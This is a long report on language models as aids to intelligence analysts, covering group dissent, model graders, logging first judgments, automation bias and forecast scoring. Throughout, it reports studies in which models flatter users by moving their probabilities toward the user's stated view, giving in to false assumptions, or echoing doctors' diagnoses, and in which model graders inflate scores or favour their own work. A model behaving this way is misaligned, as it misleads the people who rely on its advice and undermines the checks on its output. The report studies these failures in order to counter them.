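An earlier experiment with twice as many groups was less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. People shared more information when GPT-4o or a human facilitated the discussion, but the final choices didn't significantly improve with either.

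Rank makes disagreement harder, so a junior analyst may not object to a draft the branch chief likes. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put one "junior" participant in each group with three "seniors". When a model posted counterarguments every eight turns, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the juniors could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study focused on how people experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show whether their decisions improved. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant gave a good reason to value such a tool, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different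 opinion".

Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement, at least among people. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. In an earlier study, the assigned advocate had mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. But Nemeth also said that challenging a unanimous majority frees other people to speak, even when the challenger is wrong. A model could plausibly provide that benefit without believing anything.

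A colleague's objection also differs from a model's as evidence. Suppose a colleague objects to 60% of bad judgments and 10% of good ones. This colleague is six times as likely to object if the judgment is bad, so by Bayes' rule, a reviewer who thought the odds were even before hearing the objection should then be about 86% sure that the judgment is bad. A model told to attack the draft will object every time, so the mere fact that it objected is no evidence that the judgment is bad.

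The content of the objection can still be valuable. If the model points to a report of blood supplies at the field hospitals, and the analyst opens the report and confirms that it mentions them, it doesn't matter who or what raised the point. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this with a study of conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered people's belief by about 12 points. The researchers tried several other variants, and only the one without facts may have lost more than half of the usual effect. The facts generally supported the AI's position in those conversations, but an analyst can't assume the same about a disputed judgment.

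To decide how much weight to give a model's argument against a judgment, the analyst can also ask the model to argue against the opposite judgment, as in the earlier check for sycophancy. If the case against "an invasion is likely" sounds just as strong as the case against "an invasion is unlikely", the analyst should ignore the rhetoric in both and check the facts.

### Grading a draft

Coulthart and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to check the Iran text against ICD 203 and ICD 206, but again did not score the result. The Belfer Center report *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a tool would have to do to meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives. McMahon, a US government analyst, uses the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The tool should report that the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, not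 just that the suspect drove "evasively", which is a judgment. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusions. It should also explain why the evidence for each alternative is weaker.

These are good requirements, and McMahon thought that tools might well meet them, but the report didn't include a test. It also proposed adding a rule to ICD 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment", but an outsider has no way to check whether they do.

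There is now more evidence on models as graders, though little of it concerns intelligence products. A recurring problem is that models grade too generously. In *Before the Action*, a model also scored each set of hypotheses from 1 to 5, and every entrant averaged at least 4.0. Kimi K2.5 scored 4.08 even though it won only 12% of its direct comparisons. ODNI's evaluators also use an absolute scale, from poor to excellent, and a manager can't tell which draft to send back if the grader rates nearly everything good. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), a study of reporting on peacebuilding, human experts gave GPT's reports 62% of the points and those by another model, LLaMA, 64%. When GPT graded the same reports, it gave them 100% and 93%.

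GPT gave the perfect score to its own work, which looks like favouritism, but its preference may have been partly right, because the experts chose GPT's report 76% of the time when they simply picked the better one. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of faults in vehicle software, took precautions against favouritism. Claude Sonnet 5 had written the hypotheses and also judged them, so the researchers added a model judge from another company and reported both models' judgments separately from those of the human experts.

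Model graders are better at ranking tools than at judging a single draft. Across 1,500 comparisons in *Before the Action*, the main model judge ranked the competing models in almost the same order as human experts did. A second model judge produced a very similar ranking, but the two judges agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons. An agency could reasonably use such a grader to choose between two tools after several hundred drafts, but it shouldn't rely on the grader's verdict on a single draft. The subject also matters, since agreement with the experts was almost perfect in finance but much weaker in biomedicine.

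How well a model judge agrees with human labels can also depend on who wrote the text. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared four model judges with human labels on humanitarian situation reports, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect). For GPT-5.6 Luna, kappa was 0.76 on items from professional reports but only 0.47 on items from machine-written ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. An agency that tested its grader on old products written by people would therefore overestimate how well it grades drafts written by models.

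An analyst who runs the check personally can also influence the grade, because models tend to agree with views the user has stated. Models may have less room to do this when checking written standards than when answering questions about philosophy or politics, but an analyst who asks "I think this meets the standards, can you check?" still reveals which answer they want.

### When the writer is also the checker

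The CIA plans assistants that would both help to draft key judgments and check drafts. Suppose one writes that this army routinely takes field hospitals on large exercises, and correctly labels this as an assumption. The same model then grades the draft against standards the agency set in advance, finds a clearly labelled assumption and gives it full marks. Anyone can read the grade, but if the claim is false because of something in the model's training, a check by the same model is unlikely to reveal the error.

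The obvious remedy is to use a different model, and models do differ in their judgments. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) used two models to compare research proposals from the same pair of systems. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the first system's proposals for clarity 77% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 34% of the time. For novelty, the rates were close, at 89% and 93%. An analyst who saw both sets of results could pick the more favorable grader, so the agency should decide in advance which model will grade.

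Different models can also share weaknesses. Companies train them on much of the same public text and often use similar methods to make them give replies people like. In the long conversations described earlier, models from four companies all gave in on most of the false assumptions that a user kept pressing.

Shared errors can remove much of the benefit of a second grader. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the errors. Suppose instead that the second model repeats the first one's result half the time and is independent the other half. The share that both miss is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 12%. Adding the second model therefore cuts missed errors from 20% to 12%, rather than to the 4% an agency would expect if it assumed independence.

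An agency can measure how often two models miss the same errors by planting 100 known errors in old drafts and counting the ones both miss. General agreement rates aren't a substitute, because two models may often disagree when they grade clarity and still both miss that a draft's leave schedules date from last year.

A new conversation with the same model removes the pressure that built up in the old one, provided the tool doesn't carry over its memory. The draft still reveals the analyst's view, because a good product states its main judgment in the first line. To avoid this, the analyst could give the new session only the reports, ask for the probability of each hypothesis, and then compare the answer with the draft. To test for deference, the agency could have two sessions mark the same draft, telling one that the author is confident and the other that the author has doubts. The marks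 should be the same. Neither method corrects errors the model learned in training or recovers a report that the first search missed.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, is trying to address the missing reports. Its REASON programme aims to build software that comments on a draft's evidence and reasoning as a grammar checker comments on its sentences. The software is also meant to find more evidence, including evidence against the analyst's view. A separate team is to test whether it works, which is better than having the builders test it themselves.

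A human reviewer doing spot checks can open the leave schedules and read the date, but the checks work only if the reviewer looks in the right place. Suppose an agency produces 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain a serious error, and the model flags 70 of those and none of the sound ones. A reviewer who reads only the flagged drafts will never see the other 30 bad ones, and may conclude that the model catches everything. If the reviewer instead reads 50 of the 930 unflagged drafts, chosen at random, there is about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 30. Finding one would show that the model misses serious errors, though it wouldn't correct the rest.

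The reviewer should also grade each draft before seeing the model's grade, because seeing a pass first makes automation bias more likely. A reviewer who has only an hour for the border product should probably skip the model's grade and find out how many of the 14 past exercises had field hospitals.

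## Does recording a judgment before asking the model protect it?

When an analyst writes down a judgment before opening a language model, reviewers can compare it with the later view and spot drift much more easily. Whether the analyst also becomes more accurate depends on the deadline, the quality of the model and how the analyst uses it. In experiments, answering first helped people with puzzles, made no clear difference to doctors' overall scores, and seemed to worsen the performance of people who had only ten minutes. Writing down a judgment can also make the analyst less willing to change it. Deciding in advance what would change it should reduce that risk, as long as the analyst commits to revising it in either direction.

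### What the analyst writes down

The first entry can be short. It gives the judgment, a probability, a deadline, the main evidence, and what would change the analyst's mind. The analyst files it where nobody can edit it, and only then opens the model. Every later change in the probability gets a new line, with the evidence that caused it. The border analyst's log might look like this:

| When | Chance of invasion within 30 days | Reason | Reviewer's verdict |
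|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March, before opening the model | 50% | Large build-up, but the ministry says the exercise ends on 14 March. If the field hospitals leave by Friday, 20%. If they stay, 70%. | Starting point |
| Wednesday 4 March, 10:00 | 30% | A reliable source in one brigade sent leave schedules that fit the 14 March date. | Justified |
| Wednesday 4 March, 16:30 | 15% | Long discussion with the model, which made a convincing case that an invasion would cost too much. No new reports. | Drift |

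The reviewer can read the leave schedules and decide whether they justify Wednesday morning's change. No new information arrived between that morning and the afternoon, and an invasion would have cost just as much on Monday.

The probabilities also show how much evidence each change needs. Going from 50% to 30% divides the odds of an invasion by about 2.3, and going from 30% to 15% divides them by about 2.4. The analyst has therefore given a conversation slightly more weight than the leave schedules.

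If an analyst uses the model to find a misread date or an overlooked report, the analyst should record the mistake or the report in the log instead of citing the model, so that a colleague can check it without reading the chat.

On Friday the hospitals are still at the border. On Monday the analyst had judged that this would raise the probability from 50% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. If this evidence is independent of the leave schedules, it should raise the probability from 30% back to 50%. From 15%, it raises the probability to only 29%, so the analyst would call an invasion "unlikely" in the product when the evidence supports a "roughly even chance". Without the log, nobody could trace that error to Wednesday afternoon.

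### Who should answer first?

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images with help from an AI. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, and others saw them only after making a provisional decision. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) cites that study as evidence of anchoring, in which an answer that people see early pulls their own towards it.

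An AI's suggestion can strongly influence a person's judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

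More recent experiments with language models give mixed results. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. People who worked without AI got 33% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who answered first and then consulted it got 67%.

That is a large gain, but ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct. The 41 people who had it from the start sent 26 prompts between them, while the 39 who answered first sent 52. Trying the puzzle alone may simply have persuaded people to ask for help. If the answers had been wrong, asking more often could have done more harm.

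Everett and colleagues ran a trial with 70 doctors, who diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Doctors who answered first averaged 75% unaided and 82% after seeing the model's opinion. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored about nine points higher than the doctors who answered first. The model alone scored close to 90%, so following it was usually a good idea.

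*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used the task closest to an analyst's work. Its 393 participants had to decide whether a city should accept a company's offer over polluted water. They had seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references and judgments about the sources, and lost points for mistakes such as invented facts.

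| When the model was available | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the model from the start clearly beat those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better, although the differences could be due to chance. But they did no better than people who had no model, so the apparent benefit came from working alone rather than from combining that work with the model's help.

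The ten-minute result doesn't rule out recording a first judgment when a deadline is close. People with late access spent two-thirds of their time without the model, whereas an analyst with an hour could write a probability and two lines of evidence in a few minutes. But an agency that required a full draft before analysts could open the model might well get worse products in a crisis.

### Does answering first prevent automation bias?

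Recording a person's first answer makes it possible to measure how they respond to advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct answer for wrong advice. Under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

The largest national security study of this question predates most work on language models. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Participants answered, received a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. When the advice supposedly came from an AI, the rate was highest for people with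 a moderate background in AI (25%), compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

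The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably a misleading measure of how stubbornly people keep their first answers. It is based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which people had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to reject.

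The cadets' advantage on wrong advice is more convincing. They got 77% correct in practice, against 52%, so they probably had more correct answers that wrong advice could change. Their training may explain the difference, but so might the three years between the surveys. Everyone in both studies answered before getting advice, so neither study measured the effect of answering first.

Training doesn't reliably protect people from a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3%, while the doctors who received the original suggestions scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14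 points, and it was probably about twice as large on the three flawed cases, since the other three had no planted errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Agencies still need an experiment that combines these designs by planting errors in the model's advice and having a random half of the analysts record their judgment before seeing it. This would show whether recording a judgment first makes analysts better at rejecting bad advice or just less willing to take any advice.

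### When the first view hardens

The serious objection to recording a judgment is that people may then defend it. Hussein Keke and colleagues describe a theory of reasoning in which noticing a conflict makes people think harder, but some use the extra thought to consider other answers while others look for reasons to keep their first one. An analyst who has just filed "50%" under their own name may well look for reasons to keep it, and a model that tends to agree with its user will supply them. Recording the judgment, which is meant to guard against the model's agreement, could then strengthen the analyst's own confirmation bias.

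ODNI warns in ICD 203 that analysis should not be "unduly constrained by previous judgments" when new developments call for a change. Pangea Research's *ATS 7* gives the example of an analyst who reports a moderate risk in January. No single development over the next few months is dramatic enough to prompt a revision, so the analyst still reports a moderate risk in June, although the overall picture has changed substantially.

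Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance of invasion, and eight independent reports arrive, each 1.3 times as probable if an invasion is coming as if it isn't. The first report raises the chance to just under 25%, a change that is easy to dismiss. All eight together raise it to 67%. An analyst who compares each report separately with the original judgment and writes "no significant change" eight times will still have an estimate of 20%. To avoid this, the analyst should schedule regular reviews of all the evidence since the first entry, taken together.

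Some evidence suggests that people's views become more one-sided when they work alone. Zhi and colleagues measured the gap between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer in each essay. Among people without a model, the average gap was 2.5 arguments for those given ten minutes and 4.4 for those given 30. Part of that rise reflects longer essays. But people who got the model for the last ten of their 30 minutes had an average gap of 3.4, even though they made about as many arguments as those who worked alone for 30 minutes.

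In the saved drafts, 15 of the 48 people in that group became less one-sided after the model became available. Eight of those 15 had argued only against the offer, then added about two arguments in its favour. One had asked the model neutrally whether the city should accept or reject the money. However, 31% of the group used the model for confidence and reassurance, which would be more likely to preserve a hardened view.

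The doctors who answered first sometimes changed their answers after seeing the model's opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They may still have stuck too closely to their first answers, since the doctors who saw the model's opinion first did better on those questions.

How much accuracy an analyst loses by sticking to a hardened view depends on how accurate the analyst and the model are. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the analyst is right 60% of the time and the model 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the model will be right in 32 of every 44 disagreements. An analyst who never changes an answer gets 60% right, and one who always defers gets 80%. To do better than deferring, the analyst must pick the right side in more than 73% of the disagreements.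 A recorded first answer makes those disagreements visible, but it improves accuracy only if the analyst then goes back to the reports.

### Does it help to write down what would change your mind?

Defenders of the first entry can reply that it records both a conclusion and a commitment to raise the estimate if the hospitals are still in place on Friday. If they are, an analyst who has grown attached to the exercise explanation has to raise the estimate or break a written commitment that a reviewer can see.

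The 20% and 70% in Monday's entry have to fit together. Today's probability should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the hospitals will leave, then:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%

An analyst who wrote "20% if they leave, no change if they stay" would be inconsistent, because those estimates average 38% instead of 50%. If the hospitals' departure would be reassuring, their continued presence has to be at least a little worrying. This rule makes it harder to list only developments that would support the favoured view, and anyone can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

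This protection is incomplete. Nobody had listed the leave schedules in advance, so the analyst had to judge their weight after seeing them. An analyst can also list developments that will almost certainly never happen, or ones that could support either conclusion, like many of the indicators in the earlier experiment on ACH. None of the experiments on the order of advice asked people to write down what would change their minds. The case for doing so is therefore based on arithmetic and common sense, and agencies should test it.

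### Keep the record out of the chat

An analyst who has recorded a judgment may be tempted to paste it into the model and ask for comments. Everett and colleagues' trial shows how this can go wrong. The doctors who answered first gave the model their answers along with the case, and the researchers had told the model to complete its own independent analysis before considering those answers.

After seeing a doctor's diagnoses, the model failed to produce an independent list of its own. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model hadn't seen a doctor's answer, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. To the doctor, the list would have looked like a second opinion, even though it was partly based on the doctor's own diagnoses.

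*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found a related problem in simulated consultations, where all six models became markedly less accurate when the patient brought a biased view of the illness. Ordinary conversation without such a view changed accuracy by no more than six percentage points, so the bias affected accuracy more than the length of the conversation did.

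This is another reason to give the model only the reports and a neutral question, since telling it to ignore the analyst's view isn't enough. The model can also influence the analyst. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who used a model before thinking alone came up with ideas more similar to the model's than people who used it afterwards did.

### A second analyst who sees neither answer

The first entry can show that a conversation changed the analyst's view, but not that the view was wrong to begin with. To check the original view, an agency could ask a second analyst to read the reports and record a probability without seeing the first analyst's judgment or the model's answer.

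Suppose the first analyst says 30% and the second says 60%. The reviewer can ask which reports each relied on, and may find that only the second opened the report about blood supplies. If the second analyst had seen "30%" first, they might have settled on 40%, and the reviewer might not have asked.

The second analyst also needs a separate way of finding the evidence, or both will miss the same reports. Letting the first analyst choose a few key reports saves time, but it tests only how the second analyst interprets them.

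Someone other than the first analyst should settle the disagreement, because people can resist advice from a human as easily as advice from a machine. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and trained.

A second reading takes hours of a scarce person's time, so agencies can't get one for every item in a daily briefing. It makes most sense for key judgments where a mistake would have serious consequences. For routine products, the first entry takes much less time and still gives the reviewer something to check.

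### Will people keep to what they wrote?

Scientists have a similar practice called preregistration. Before they see their results, they post a dated plan on a public site, with their hypotheses and how they will analyse the data. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can find out by comparing it with the published paper.

The aircraft studies show how much choice researchers still have after preregistering. Horowitz and Kahn preregistered their experiment, which used an index of each person's background in AI. They gave factual knowledge a weight of one-fifth in the index because only 25 of roughly 9,000 people had answered both quiz questions correctly. That reason depends on the answers, so they seem to have chosen the weight after seeing the data. In the West Point study, 33 of the 236 cadets got both questions right, and Kahn and colleagues raised the weight to one-third.

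They disclosed both choices and gave their reasons, as a good change log would, so a reader who disagrees can object. If they had changed the weights without saying so, a reader would have had to compare the two studies line by line to notice. These papers show that researchers can still make choices after preregistering a study, but they can't show how often other researchers change their plans without telling anyone.

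Some unplanned changes are worth making. Everett and colleagues hadn't planned to check whether the model was copying the doctors, but did so after the person running the sessions noticed the pattern in the transcripts. They labelled the analysis exploratory. An analyst's log should likewise allow for unexpected evidence and mark which changes the analyst anticipated in the first entry.

People also depart from procedures without meaning to hide anything. In the same trial, six of the 43 doctors in the group that answered first didn't follow the instructions for every case, even with a facilitator available throughout. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, and others continued an old conversation instead of starting a new one. Hussein Keke and colleagues got better compliance by building the step into the software. Their participants could skip the first answer, but only one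 did, on one puzzle.

An agency could do the same by having analysts enter a first judgment in its analytic platform before the model opens. The platform should record the time and keep every version. Otherwise, an analyst could change Monday's 50% estimate on Thursday without leaving a record. Even then, a timestamp can't prove that the analyst hadn't already asked a different model on another machine.

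## Can scoring forecasts against events keep judgments honest?

Scoring forecasts against events can expose judgment drift that a reviewer would miss, because neither the analyst nor the model can argue an outcome away. But it takes dozens of forecasts to tell poor judgment from bad luck, and many intelligence judgments never have a clear outcome. In a large Canadian study, researchers could score only about four in ten judgments. Those forecasts were very accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Language models now forecast public events about as well as expert human forecasters, so agencies have good reason to score the models too.

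### How the score works

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An analyst who gives ten events a 70% chance each is well calibrated if seven of them happen.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The ten forecasts at 70% score:

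(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

Now suppose the analyst had discussed each forecast with an agreeable model and raised it to 90%. The same seven events happen, and the score is:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

The extra confidence made the forecasts no better than saying 50% every time. It improved the score slightly on the seven events that happened and worsened it much more on the three that didn't.

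In general, if an event's true probability is p and the analyst states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the expected score is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is a penalty for stating a probability q that differs from p, the probability the analyst believes. The penalty is zero only when q equals p, so analysts get their best expected score by stating what they believe rather than shading the number to please a manager.

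Besides calibration, useful forecasts need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In the border example, one of the last 20 build-ups led to an invasion. An analyst who gave each build-up a 5% chance of invasion would have been perfectly calibrated but would have given no warning of the one that happened.

An agency must also decide who records the outcome. Argument can't change what happened, but people can still dispute whether a raid by 40 soldiers was an invasion. If the analyst or the model that helped with the forecast settles that question, the score is no longer an external check.

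### How little one outcome proves

The border analyst's log went from 50% to 30% after a real report, then to 15% after a long conversation with a model. Each entry would score as follows:

| Stated chance of invasion | Score if the army invades | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

If 30% was the right estimate, there is a 70% chance that no invasion happens, in which case the drifted entry gets the best score. An analyst who looked only at this case would learn to trust the conversation.

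If an analyst gives a 90% chance to events that really have a 70% chance, it takes roughly 85 independent forecasts to distinguish the scoring penalty clearly from bad luck. The 15 analysts in the Canadian study averaged about 100 scored forecasts each over nearly seven years, so a single analyst might wait most of that time for a clear answer. Together, they made 85 forecasts in about five months. Scores are therefore more useful for judging an office, a method or a model than for judging one person, at least in the short run.

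### Canada's record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's strategic intelligence unit. Analysts made the forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011 and gave each one a numerical probability in internal drafts. Two experts from outside the division then determined the outcomes.

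The average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Assigning every event the overall rate at which the events occurred would have produced a score of 0.240. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The analysts' main fault was under-confidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The problem was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which suggests that analysts became more cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences.

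An agreeable model might therefore have improved these analysts' scores by making them more confident. A fixed correction is safer because it treats every forecast alike, whereas a sycophantic model pushes towards whatever the analyst already favours. When Mandel and Barnes replaced 75% with 90%, 25% with 10%, and so on across the scale, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

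These good results could have come from easy questions. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined this possibility in a larger set of reports, converting terms such as "likely" into numbers. They again found that the forecasts were very well calibrated but not confident enough. Forecasts among the key judgments, which are unlikely to be trivial, were as good as the rest.

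All the forecasts in the first study predate language models. They show that analysts can be well calibrated without a model's help, and an agency can use them as a baseline for comparison with analysts who use one.

### What makes forecasters better

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers score their answers. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some people were reliably better than others, so their results weren't just luck. Training in probabilistic reasoning predicted greater accuracy, and so did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

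According to *Developing expert political judgment*, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, and practice helped separately. For an analyst who scores 0.21, that is a gain of about 0.01 to 0.02. In the earlier example, drifting from 70% to 90% worsened the score by 0.04, so one bad habit with a model could cancel the benefit of the training.

Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* reports that the best forecasters also changed their probabilities more often. That may be partly because keen people both follow the news and forecast well, but it is still a good reason not to discourage changes of mind as such. Analysts can revise a forecast every day and still be scored, provided the log keeps each version.

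### Forecasting with a model's help

Language models can make ordinary people better forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online six questions about future events. Those who could consult an advanced model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group. This held even when the researchers had instructed the model to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often such events usually happen).

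The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts, so the experiment doesn't compare using a model with working alone. It also used very few questions, only six, and one had a large effect on the results. Without that question, the gains were 41% for the model with good instructions and 29% for the one with bad instructions. Analysts' main worry is a model that agrees with the user, but the researchers didn't tell either model to do that.

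A poorly calibrated model can still be useful, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). In that experiment, 300 people estimated probabilities for images before and after seeing an AI's output, and some of them saw output from an overly cautious system. Excessive caution may help if people tend to be too sure of themselves, but an agreeable model is more likely to be overconfident than overly cautious.

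Models shift their probabilities towards the user's view. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person's opinion, and with the user's own. Some of the questions were about how a partly finished conversation would end. The average shift would move Claude Haiku 4.5 from 50% to about 54%, GPT-4o-mini to 60%, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B to 76%.

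For GPT-4o-mini, about four-fifths of the shift also appeared when the opinion was someone else's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly found that models often moved towards a claim whoever made it. When a source described as reliable contradicted the user, the models more often agreed with the source. So some of what looks like flattery may be a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. Either way, the analyst gets back a number that partly reflects their own opinion.

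A single shift of this size is almost harmless, but repeated shifts are dangerous. If the right answer is 50%, saying 60% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Suppose the analyst then adopts the 60%, presents it to the model the next day as their own view, and gets another push of the same strength. After five rounds they would be at 88%, and the penalty would be about 0.14. Atwell and colleagues didn't test this loop, but an agency could easily do so by scoring every version of a forecast, not just the last.

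### How good are the models themselves?

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI systems and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point gap means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap means about 0.25% less. The top four individual forecasters in the summer 2026 round were still human.

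The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

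Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. The company, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and did little updating. The objections are fair, and the institute acknowledges that the baseline is old. They apply much less to Metaculus, whose professionals forecast live and, in the spring round, could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Although the two benchmarks have different weaknesses, they support the same conclusion.

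A more serious problem for intelligence work is that some of this skill may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench takes many questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none reliably beat the price they were given. These included the superforecasters' median, so the finding isn't a reason to prefer people. But an analyst judging a secret troop movement often has no market price to copy, so an agency should test models on its own questions.

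The questions also need to be unresolved, for the same reason that the 9/11 case was a poor test. Telling a model to forget an outcome doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. It also points out that professional forecasters use language models too, so the human forecasts in these contests are already partly assisted.

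An agency could run a fairly simple test with the log described earlier. For each question, it would record the analyst's first probability, the model's answer to a neutral prompt that leaves out the analyst's view, and the analyst's final probability. After a few hundred outcomes, it could score and compare the three sets of forecasts. If the final forecasts did worse than the model's, the analysts would be disregarding good advice, and if they did worse than the analysts' first forecasts, the conversations with the model would be making the analysts less accurate.

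### Judgments that never get a score

Much of what analysts write isn't a forecast at all. The internal Canadian reports contained 3,881 judgments, and the number that Mandel and Barnes could use shrank at every stage:

| Stage | Judgments left | Why others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 | |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | They explained events or began with an "if" |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 | The wording was too vague, such as "could" or "might" |
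| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | The forecast was imprecise or the evidence was mixed |
| Forecasts in the analysis | 1,514 | Teams made them or data were missing |

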